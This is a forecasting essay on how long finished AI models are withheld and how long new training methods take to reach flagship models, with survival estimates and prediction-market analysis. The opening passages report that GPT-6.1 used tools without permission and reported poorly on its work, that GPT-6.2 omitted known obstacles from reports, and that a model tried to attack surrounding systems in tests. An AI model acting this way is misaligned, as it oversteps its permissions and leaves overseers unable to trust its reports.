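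The weakness was partly a side effect of an improvement. OpenAI wanted an agent that would keep going when it met an obstacle, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that 6.1 was better at this. But a more persistent agent is also more likely to try to use a tool without permission. A score for completed tasks could therefore rise while the model became less fit for release.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was 17 to 47 days after the planned release of GPT-6.1, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch it. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that developers and subscribers on several paid plans got Astra the same day. GPT-6.1 itself had not come out, but Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI may use its base for further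 training, so some of the model may reach users under another name.

Outsiders can't easily tell what 6.2 did well enough to pass. According to the OpenAI safety findings covered in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was also one reason OpenAI shelved 6.1. Presumably 6.1 was worse, but without scores for both models on the same tests, a forecaster can't work out how bad a result has to be before OpenAI cancels a release.

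### Several release dates for one model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that only approved organisations could use it. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says Anthropic later split access to its strongest models, launching Claude Fable 5.1 for general use on 1 September and keeping Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations.

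| Model | In use or working at the developer | Selected partners | Public, with limits | Public, with all main functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | By February 2023 (Microsoft) | March 2023 | September 2023 (image input) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Not released | Not released |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | Advanced cyber functions restricted |
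| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Not known | Shelved | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before 17 November 2026 | Not known | 17 November 2026 | Advanced cyber functions restricted |

The last column may stay empty for some models. OpenAI always meant to sell image input widely, but it has no evident plan to give everyone Astra's cyberattack capabilities. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 came with additional filters on cybersecurity requests, and that OpenAI was still working to give verified specialists tools with fewer restrictions.

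Access can also end. According to the same blog post, the US government cut off access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, and access returned in July with the government involved. If that account is right, "Has the public had access by 30 June?" and "Does the public have access on 30 June?" could have had different answers for the same model.

### Why developers wait

Safety testing is the best-documented reason for holding back a finished model, and in 2026 it included building new tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time, tried this in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often, and it refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber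 help, compared with 59% for Sol.

Developers can gain publicity from these delays, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The 6.1 decision is harder to dismiss as publicity, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its developer conference and had to admit that the newer model was worse in some respects than the one already on sale.

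Some models are delayed because they are expensive to serve, as the gold-medal version of Deep Think was, and safety measures now add to that expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during research takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. It has added similar monitoring to public use of Astra with tools. Costs can also fall between releases. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

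Commercial timing is the hardest reason to check because companies seldom describe it. A developer might hold a model until a rival launches, or announce a result long before it has a product. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. The model could therefore produce such manuscripts by October, but readers can't tell from them whether safety, cost or timing kept it from users.

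Governments and partners can also affect who gets access first. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay, which suggests that nobody had ordered the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first. This lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have the same tool, but it also means a model can be in commercial use while the public has no access to it.

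### What exists and what people can use

When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September 2026, the model available to the public was still GPT-5.6 Sol. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that Astra was significantly more capable in internal tests. In OpenAI's launch figures, the gap varied widely between tests. Sol scored 22.4% and Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing work, while Sol scored 59.9% and Astra 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test.

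Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI model would score above 60% on Terminal-Bench Science by the end of August. Astra could probably have done so by then, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used it, and OpenAI had not published the score. The answer depends on whether the question requires that a model exist, that its developer disclose the result, or that the public have access. GPT-4 existed about seven months before OpenAI disclosed its results and released it. OpenAI disclosed its Olympiad model's result at once, and the public got access to comparable ability four months later.

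Scores published at launch can also overstate what users get. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on the public version, which should refuse such requests. A forecast of AI's effect on cybercrime therefore needs a separate estimate of who has the unrestricted model.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the gap is widening for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. Mythos Preview and Astra's advanced cyber functions also remained closed to the public long after selected users had access.

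The trend is less clear for other abilities. Astra's known minimum delay of 27 days is much shorter than GPT-4's seven months, and GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 by only 75 days. But the comparison with GPT-4 is poor because GPT-4's delay starts at the end of training and Astra's starts at a safety warning. OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally deployed model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

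If a forecaster expects some ability to exist in a laboratory by the end of June 2027, these cases would put public access roughly between late July 2027 and the end of January 2028. The developer may also never release the first model with the ability, as happened with GPT-6.1, and the public may instead get it from a successor or a rival. For an ability that helps attackers, this range is too early, and full public access may never come.

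## What explains the differences, and how to estimate a method's adoption date

When a developer holds back a finished model, the delay is usually weeks or months, but years can pass before a leading developer builds a flagship model with a new method. The table compares the methods from the earlier sections, with dates up to the end of November 2026. A dash means the method had not reached that milestone by then.

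| Method | Paper | Proof at scale | First release | Flagship use | Default use | Months from paper to flagship use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | May 2023 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2023 | Apr 2024 | 2 |
| Learned sparse attention | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | Late 2026, narrowly | 7 |
| Muon | Dec 2024 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | Unknown | 7 |
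| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jul 2026 | – | 8½ |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | Mid-2023 | 9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Dec 2024 | Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | Feb 2026 | – | 14 |
| Mamba | Dec 2023 | Mar 2024 | Mar 2024 | Feb 2025 | – | 15 |
| Image diffusion | Jun 2020 | Dec 2021 | Apr 2022 | Apr 2022 | End of 2022 | 22 |
| Reasoning trained on checkable answers | Mar 2022 | Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 | Feb 2025 | Mid-2025 | 35 |
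| Transformer | Jun 2017 | Oct 2019 | Nov 2018 | Jun 2020 | 2020 | 36 |
| Learning from human preferences | Jun 2017 | Sep 2020 | 2022 | Nov 2022 | 2023 | 65 |
| Mixture of experts | Jan 2017 | Jan 2017 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2024 | 2025 | 85 |
| Text diffusion | Jul 2021 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | – | – | Over 64 |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | Apr 2024 | – | – | – | – | Over 31 |
| Neural differential equations (in language models) | Jun 2018 | – | – | – | – | Over 101 |
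| Capsules | Oct 2017 | – | – | – | – | Over 109 |

Among the twelve methods that reached flagship use, the longest lag is more than forty times the shortest. Several explanations account for part of this spread, but each is wrong for at least one case.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is the decades that neural networks spent out of favour, when general-purpose processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

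Software can also favour some methods over others. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which made logical rules easy to write and neural networks cumbersome. Hooker expects specialised chips to make a method's success depend even more on whether it suits existing hardware. A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it paid off only if its use lasted more than three years, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had customers.

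The transformer and capsule networks both fit this account. Vaswani and colleagues chose a form of attention that chips run quickly. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech said in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022) that it would be "a real coincidence" if the fastest architecture were also the smartest. According to Hooker, capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips.

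Text diffusion fits the hardware explanation less well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that developers could neglect it because it lacks efficient hardware. But DiffusionGemma is much faster than Gemma 4 on a standard chip serving one user. Of text diffusion's main obstacles, only its poor economics on busy servers has much to do with chips, and that depends on how many users share them.

A method's fit with chips can also change after publication. S4 needed special mathematics to run at all, while Mamba-2, published 31 months later, does most of its computation in matrix multiplications, the operations that chips perform best. The fit improved because researchers adapted state space models to the chips. A forecaster who rejects a method because its first version runs slowly may therefore underestimate later versions. Hooker concedes that her argument is hard to test because nobody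 can rerun a method's history with different hardware.

### Integration, gains, data, timing and competition

The effort of integrating a method is the basis of the 12, 24 and 36-month rule discussed earlier, and it helps explain why mixture of experts was adopted slowly and FlashAttention quickly. It doesn't explain why learning from human preferences took 65 months, since that method changed only the model's parameters and OpenAI could serve the result on the same systems as GPT-3.

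The size of the gain at scale doesn't generally explain the differences either. Muon reached a flagship model in seven months, although its speedup was only about 1.1 times at the largest model size in the best controlled comparison. Mixture of experts took 85 months, even though Tian and colleagues estimated its gain at more than sevenfold for large training budgets.

Some methods aren't adopted until the right data exists or a task makes them useful. Fixed-state layers save the most when a model writes very long outputs, which few people needed before reasoning models and agents. A lack of data doesn't explain the delay for reasoning, because DeepSeek trained R1 on contest questions that had mostly been available long before anyone used them this way.

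Rush also said that developers of very large models avoid major changes because they have to collect chips and build systems years ahead. A method that misses one training run must wait for the next. This could explain several months of delay, but not the seven years that mixture of experts took. Google trained BERT, T5 and PaLM without that method while it was available. Moonshot needed less than nine months to move its new attention layer from a paper to its flagship, which suggests that planning is less rigid than Rush described.

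Competition should make developers adopt good methods sooner, and most of the short lags in the table come after ChatGPT. But it can also make them cautious. MiniMax had many rivals when it gave up linear attention in October 2025 because full attention was more reliable and had better software.

Hooker compares successful ideas to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, which need everything to go right, so that a single defect is enough for failure. If that is correct, a method's lag depends on which of its requirements is met last. Mixture of experts probably needed enough users to make serving it cheap, reasoning needed strong base models, and by 2022 almost everything FlashAttention needed was already in place. This would explain why each cause accounts for the lags of some methods and not others. However, the explanation can be made to fit almost any case in hindsight, and sixteen cases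 are too few to test six explanations properly. Forecasters can estimate a new method's adoption date by listing the requirements that are still missing and estimating when the last one will be met.

### Are lags getting shorter?

The four adopted methods with papers from 2017 to 2020 took 52 months on average to reach flagship use, while the eight with papers from 2022 onwards took 12. This comparison is biased towards shorter lags for recent papers, so it doesn't establish that lags have fallen by three quarters. By November 2026, a method published in December 2024 could not have shown a lag longer than 23 months. If a method from that month takes six years to reach a flagship, it won't raise the average until 2030.

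A fairer comparison gives every method the same 24 months after publication and leaves out those with a shorter history. Of the seven methods published before 2022, only image diffusion reached flagship use within that time. Of the five published between January 2022 and November 2024, FlashAttention, grouped-query attention and Mamba did. This is only weak evidence of faster adoption, because a split at least this favourable to the newer methods would occur about 15% of the time even if the true chance were the same in both periods.

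The two groups also contain different kinds of method. Most of the older methods were new ways to build or train a model, while several of the newer ones replace one part of a transformer. There were also hardly any flagship language models before GPT-3, so a language method from 2017 could not have reached one in much less than three years. That cause of delay is now gone, and removing it can't shorten lags a second time.

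### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could shorten the lags further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from chatbots that produced short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other reports from developers. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI wrote in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

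These figures mostly measure activity, and none measures how long a new method now takes to reach a model. Self-reported productivity gains are more relevant, but they vary from 1.4–2 times in a survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, ran a more direct test using the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly, where Muon first drew attention. Entrants had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR asked six AI models to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. The easy gains had probably gone by then, since METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed.

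Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research would speed itself up with no growth in the number of people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, with capability measured on an exponential version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The product of the three factors must exceed 1, so the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index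 has to make research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which gives a product of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59, about three fifths of what the loop needs.

That result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms, counting all stages of training, improve tenfold each year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, below 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, but developers don't publish enough to measure that growth. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper also finds that the feedback has been getting stronger.

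AI's effect on lags depends on which kinds of research it speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are cheap to check, as when an agent makes a model run faster. They expect smaller gains for new architectures, which take expensive experiments to judge, because an agent with a good idea still needs chips to test it. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

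A step that hasn't improved can also limit the gain from improving another. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each take one unit of computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of only 1.8 times. Agents that write kernels may therefore remove one common cause of delay without shortening the wait for large-scale tests. It seems reasonable to expect shorter lags for kernels and optimizers, but there is little evidence yet on architectures.

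### Why averaging successes misleads

The twelve adopted methods took 25 months on average to reach flagship use, and eight did so within two years. Anyone who applies that two-thirds rate to a new paper is assuming that developers will eventually adopt its method.

Treating every unadopted method as a failure is wrong too. In mid-2023, Gwern kept a long list of proposals for more efficient attention, none of which had displaced standard attention outside a few niches. A forecaster who judged the whole field a failure at that point would have been wrong, because within three years linear attention and learned sparse attention were both in flagship models.

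A method that has not yet been adopted is right-censored, meaning that its current age is only a minimum for its lag. One example is Aurora, an optimizer meant to improve on Muon. Clark's newsletter on AI research reports that Aurora reached a loss of 2.26 in a test on models with 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 2.31 for Muon and 2.33 for NorMuon, a variant of Muon. An independent researcher confirmed the advantage on a smaller model. NorMuon dates from October 2025, so Aurora can have been available for at most 13 months. No flagship model is known to have used it in that time, but one could still adopt it later.

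### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of methods still waiting for flagship use t months after their papers. The product runs over every age up to t at which at least one method reached flagship use. At each such age, nᵢ is the number of methods still waiting and under observation just before it, and dᵢ is the number adopted at that age. A young method counts in nᵢ only up to its present age, because there is no information about later months.

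The calculation below uses the sixteen methods in the first table and Aurora, with Aurora's age set at 13 months.

| Months since paper | Still waiting (n) | Adopted (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 14/16 | 0.82 |
| 8½ | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.58 |
| 22 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.51 |
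| 35 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.44 |
| 36 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.37 |
| 65 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.28 |
| 85 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.18 |

Between 9 and 14 months, n falls by two because FlashAttention has reached a flagship and Aurora's history ends. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks drop out at 31 months and text diffusion at 64, also because their histories end.

At 24 months, S is 0.51, so the estimated chance of flagship use within two years is 49%, compared with 67% among the adopted methods alone. The estimated median lag is 35 months, compared with about 14 months among the adopted methods. Aurora's exact age has little effect on the two-year estimate, which stays between 49% and 50% for any age from 0 to 13 months.

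The curve can also be used to estimate the chance of adoption for a method that has already waited. An estimated 51% of methods are still waiting for flagship use at 24 months, and 37% at 48 months. A method that has gone two years without flagship use therefore has about a 27% chance of it in the next two (1 − 0.37/0.51), compared with 49% in the first two.

The estimate assumes that a method that drops out of the calculation has the same prospects as those that remain. This is reasonable when methods drop out only because of their age, but refuted methods must stay in the count. If capsules were removed in 2019, when tests gave evidence against their routing, the formula would treat them as no less promising than the rest.

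With so few cases, the uncertainty is large. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to calculate the error of such a curve, gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 73% for adoption within two years. This interval is too narrow because the cases are not independent. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention share much of their design, and the success of one made the success of the next more likely.

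### The chance for a paper published today

The larger problem is that all seventeen methods are in the sample because they became important, or at least famous. The 49% applies only to such methods, and the reader of a new paper can't know whether its method will become one of them.

The roughly fifty transformer variants that Narang and colleagues tested in 2021 are a better guide to ordinary papers. Three of them, including mixture of experts, later became common in flagship models, which is about 6 to 10% of the variants, depending on how one counts close relatives. If two thirds of successful methods succeed within two years, as in the first table, an average published modification has a 4 to 7% chance of becoming common in that time.

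Five per cent is a sensible starting point, but anything from 1% to 10% is defensible. The true figure could be lower because Narang and colleagues chose variants that had already attracted interest, and because mixture of experts took far longer than two years. It could be higher if developers now adopt methods faster.

The estimate for a method that has drawn attention and held up in another group's tests should fall between 5% and 49%. A figure of 25% seems reasonable, though that is a judgement and not a result of the calculation.

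### Forecasts that transformers would last

Several forecasting sites have hosted questions about when something will replace the transformer. Two of these are on Metaculus, which combines forecasters' probabilities. Matthew_Barnett's *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (question 4892) opened in July 2020 and was about language modelling in December 2025. will_aldred and elifland's *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (question 16179) opened in May 2024 and is about 1 January 2027.

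The second question matches a bet between Rush and Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still leads in most benchmarked language tasks on that day. People can bet play money on the same proposition in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market.

| | Oct 2024 | Jan 2025 | About Aug 2025 | Late Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 4892 (December 2025) | 85% | 87% | 90% | 95% | Closed |
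| Metaculus 16179 (January 2027) | 72% | Not known | 92% | 98% | Not known |
| Manifold, on the wager | Not known | Not known | 56% | Not known | 64% |

In November 2025, a month before question 4892 closed, Metaculus forecasters still gave it a 94% chance of resolving yes. They were right to lean heavily towards yes, since no leading developer had announced a flagship model without softmax attention by then. A high probability was also sensible early on because of the lags. To replace the transformer in December 2025, a working design would have to have been published by about 2023 and then risen quickly to the top of the benchmarks.

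The two Metaculus series are inconsistent. In October 2024, the question with the later date had the lower probability, as it should, because a rival would have another year to appear. A year later, the probability was 95% for the earlier date and 98% for the later one. If transformers lead in January 2027, they almost certainly led in December 2025 as well, so the later date should not have the higher probability. The questions are worded slightly differently. Also, only about twenty people had forecast on question 16179, compared with more than sixty on the other, so a few confident newcomers could have moved the forecast on 16179 by several points.

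The gap between Metaculus and Manifold is much larger, probably partly because the phrase "Transformer-like" is undefined. Traders asked whether hybrids such as Jamba and mixtures of experts would count. One trader reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts is still a transformer as long as its experts are, but the question about hybrids got only a trader's opinion. Rush himself was unsure in 2022 whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

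Market probabilities are much higher when a question defines its terms broadly. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves to no only if the new architecture differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. The market stood at 97% in December 2025, although it had only weeks left to run.

Wording can't easily explain the whole gap. If there is a 50% chance that a hybrid leads the benchmarks on the day, Manifold's 64% would also require a 72% chance that the judges refuse to call it transformer-like. Thin trading probably explains part of the gap. The market had drawn 129 traders by April 2026, and a bet would tie up their play money until 2027. On Metaculus, a forecaster can enter 99% without tying up anything. The Manifold price may also reflect changing opinions about research. One trader sold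 a bet on "no" after concluding that the field would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning.

Kimi K3, a hybrid with mostly fixed-state layers, shows why wording matters. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if it relies mainly on attention layers to move information between tokens, and it includes linear attention. K3 therefore qualifies if Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention, as Moonshot's researchers say. If one calls the same layers state space models, only about a quarter of K3's layers count as attention, and it doesn't qualify.

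In the 2022 interview, Potts suggested a simpler test, under which Rush loses if the winning model contains dot-product attention. Rush didn't commit to it, but K3 would also count as a transformer under that test. K3 is not clearly the best model, though, and the developers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs, so the two bettors may have to settle the bet without knowing how the winning model is built.

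Rush said in 2022 that he expected to lose the bet, partly because chipmakers would design for the transformer and make it harder to replace. He took the bet because he admired S4 and hoped that a small laboratory could still produce something radically new. In a sense one did, since fixed-state layers now make up most of the largest open model. But every large hybrid in use keeps some softmax attention, and with a month left, no known rival works without it. A probability of about 90% that Frankle wins seems better supported than either 64% or 98%. Most of the remaining doubt is about how the two of them will interpret the bet's terms.

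## Which indicators of research and investment predict later capabilities

A forecaster who gives a new method a 5% chance of becoming common in flagship models within two years can update that estimate as evidence comes in. For example, more researchers may write about the method, companies may patent it or buy more chips, or a developer may try it in a small model. These signs are leading indicators if they change before the capability does. They differ in how early they change, how well they have predicted later data, and whether outsiders can still observe them.

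### Fast-growing research clusters

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has made the largest attempt to forecast research from papers. Its method comes from *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, in which Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) sorted about 39 million papers into some 92,000 clusters based on citations between them. Each cluster represents researchers working on one problem. A cluster's growth counts as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rises by more than 8% a year from its latest peak to the third year after the forecast.

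They ranked the clusters by this score, with each quantity put on a common scale:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × newness of papers + 0.100 × change in newness of references + 0.113 × papers in top journals

Stage is highest when a cluster's share peaks in the forecast year. A cluster therefore scores well if it is still growing and its papers are mostly recent, have begun to cite newer work, and often appear in leading journals.

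Klavans and colleagues scored the forecasts with a measure from weather forecasting: hits / (hits + false alarms + misses). A forecaster who is right in one storm warning out of three and misses half of all storms scores 1 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 25%. The best storm forecasts made three days ahead score about 25%, and the researchers used that as their pass mark. In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew exceptionally after 2014. The forecasting formula picked 258 clusters, of which about 111 grew exceptionally. It was right in 43% of its picks and found 65% of the clusters that grew exceptionally, for a score of 35%. Random picks would have been right about 5% of the time.

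These results overstate how well the formula predicts. Klavans and colleagues set its weights using data from 2013 and 2014, which include the forecasts they then scored. They also set the number of picks at one and a half times the number of fast-growing clusters, which nobody knows in advance. They left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, and with those included, the score was below 25% in every year.

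A version of the method did much worse in use. CSET built it into the Map of Science, an online tool run by its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the flagged clusters went on to grow exceptionally fast. Fewer than 9% of the clusters in ETO's later data grew that fast, so the flags may have been little better than chance.

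ETO has replaced the formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports a large improvement. It tested the network on a fifth of the clusters, held out from training, but these came from the same forecast years as the training clusters. A boom in deep learning would lift clusters in both groups, so the test doesn't measure how well the network forecasts later years. The network's current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them before 2029.

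The clusters also form too late for many AI methods. According to ETO's *Documentation*, only papers more than 1,000 days old can shape the clusters, and ETO adds newer papers to existing clusters. When ETO last regrouped the papers, in December 2025, Mamba was two years old, so papers on it could not have formed their own cluster. Tencent had already used Mamba-2 in a flagship model ten months earlier.

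### Attention is easier to predict than capability

Even a perfect forecast of paper counts would predict what researchers pay attention to, which can differ from what works. Using data through 2018, Klavans and colleagues listed the ten AI clusters most likely to grow over the next three years. Generative adversarial networks, an earlier way to make images, came first, and the list also included convolutional networks, image captioning and hate speech detection. None of the ten labels mentioned transformers or language models, although Google had published BERT in October 2018. The cluster on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, may have contained some of those papers. Citations can also overstate an idea's later use, since capsule networks drew thousands of citations but never reached a flagship model.

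In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) tried to forecast which ideas researchers would combine. They extracted about 65,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers published up to 2020 and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. They then tested how well ten methods, several from a public competition, ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely researchers were to study them together one, three or five years later.

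The best methods reached an AUC of up to 93%, meaning that, given a random pair that later became linked and a random pair that didn't, they ranked the first higher up to 93% of the time. For links that at least three papers went on to make, the AUC was above 99.5%, which Krenn and colleagues could not explain. Unlike CSET's network so far, these methods have been properly tested on later years.

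Even with an AUC of 93%, most of the pairs a model flags can be wrong, because only 1 to 3% of all pairs became linked. Suppose 2% do, which is 200,000 of the 10 million. A cut-off consistent with that AUC might catch 85% of them and wrongly flag 15% of the rest. That would give 170,000 correct flags and 1.47 million false ones, so about one flag in ten would be right. A link also shows only that somebody studied two concepts together, not that the combination worked. Two of the best-connected concepts in the network, "real world" and "experimental result", are generic terms.

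### Forecasting which ideas will work

Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, forecast results instead. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers.) They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its rules, and recorded which one won on most of the benchmarks. The results for both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so differences between laboratories couldn't decide the winner.

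Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would work better. They gave it a tool for finding related papers and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times to get credit. It was right on 77% of pairs, compared with about 52% before the training. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only to 54%, so such a forecaster may need regular updating.

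The system got 29 of 45 language-processing pairs right (64.4%), while panels of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). The difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it, but the test suggests that experts find the task very hard. On ideas whose results had never been published, the system scored 63.6%, well below its main result.

A forecast of this kind can come before any experiment, so it gives a longer lead than any other indicator of whether a specific idea works. But it predicts which idea will do better in the experiments of the paper that proposes one of them, and Narang and colleagues found that most such gains did not carry over to another group's code. It also doesn't account for the cost of serving a method. A perfect forecast would have picked mixture of experts in 2017, seven years before a leading developer used it in a flagship model.

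Two later studies suggest ways to make forecasts less expensive and more accurate. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for the task matched or outperformed leading ones, though only on language-processing research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, gave language models records of real experiments. The full collection of more than 2,600 records covered nine research settings and took over 171,000 chip-hours to produce. Records from the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking.

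When models could choose only a fixed number of experiments, those with such records also found better changes. Their best gain was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. In some comparisons, adding records helped more than switching to another model. If this holds up, the most accurate forecasts will probably come from the large developers, because only they have the records of their failed experiments.

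### Patents and code

When people start to use a method, it may leave traces outside the research literature. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) tracked 1,747 papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability into code repositories and US patents. A small, highly cited share of the papers appeared in either. They took about one year to reach repositories and up to eight years to reach patents. The papers start in 2015 and the patents end in 2022, so eight years is about the longest lag the study could have observed, and some papers may take longer.

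Half of the twelve adopted methods in the previous section reached a flagship model within 14 months of the paper. Code released a year after the paper gives little warning of methods like these, and patents give none. The US patent office granted Google's patent on the transformer in October 2019, the same month Google announced that BERT, a transformer model, was helping to rank its search results.

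Patents may be more useful for estimating how fast a whole technology improves. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee compared patent data with the measured improvement rates of 30 technologies. Technologies improved faster when their patents were more central in the patent citation network. This could help forecast the cost of chips or batteries. However, the method gives one rate for a broad field, so it can't give separate rates for text diffusion and sparse attention. Language model developers also keep many of their methods out of patents.

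### Computing power and capital spending

Investment is a popular indicator because it is large and hard to fake. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that trends in computing power and capital investment help predict capabilities, because computing power follows the economics of hardware and investors who stand to lose money have reason to be well informed. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which human researchers directed and checked. But Sarma and colleagues also say that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods, so their case rests more on plausibility than on a record of accurate forecasts.

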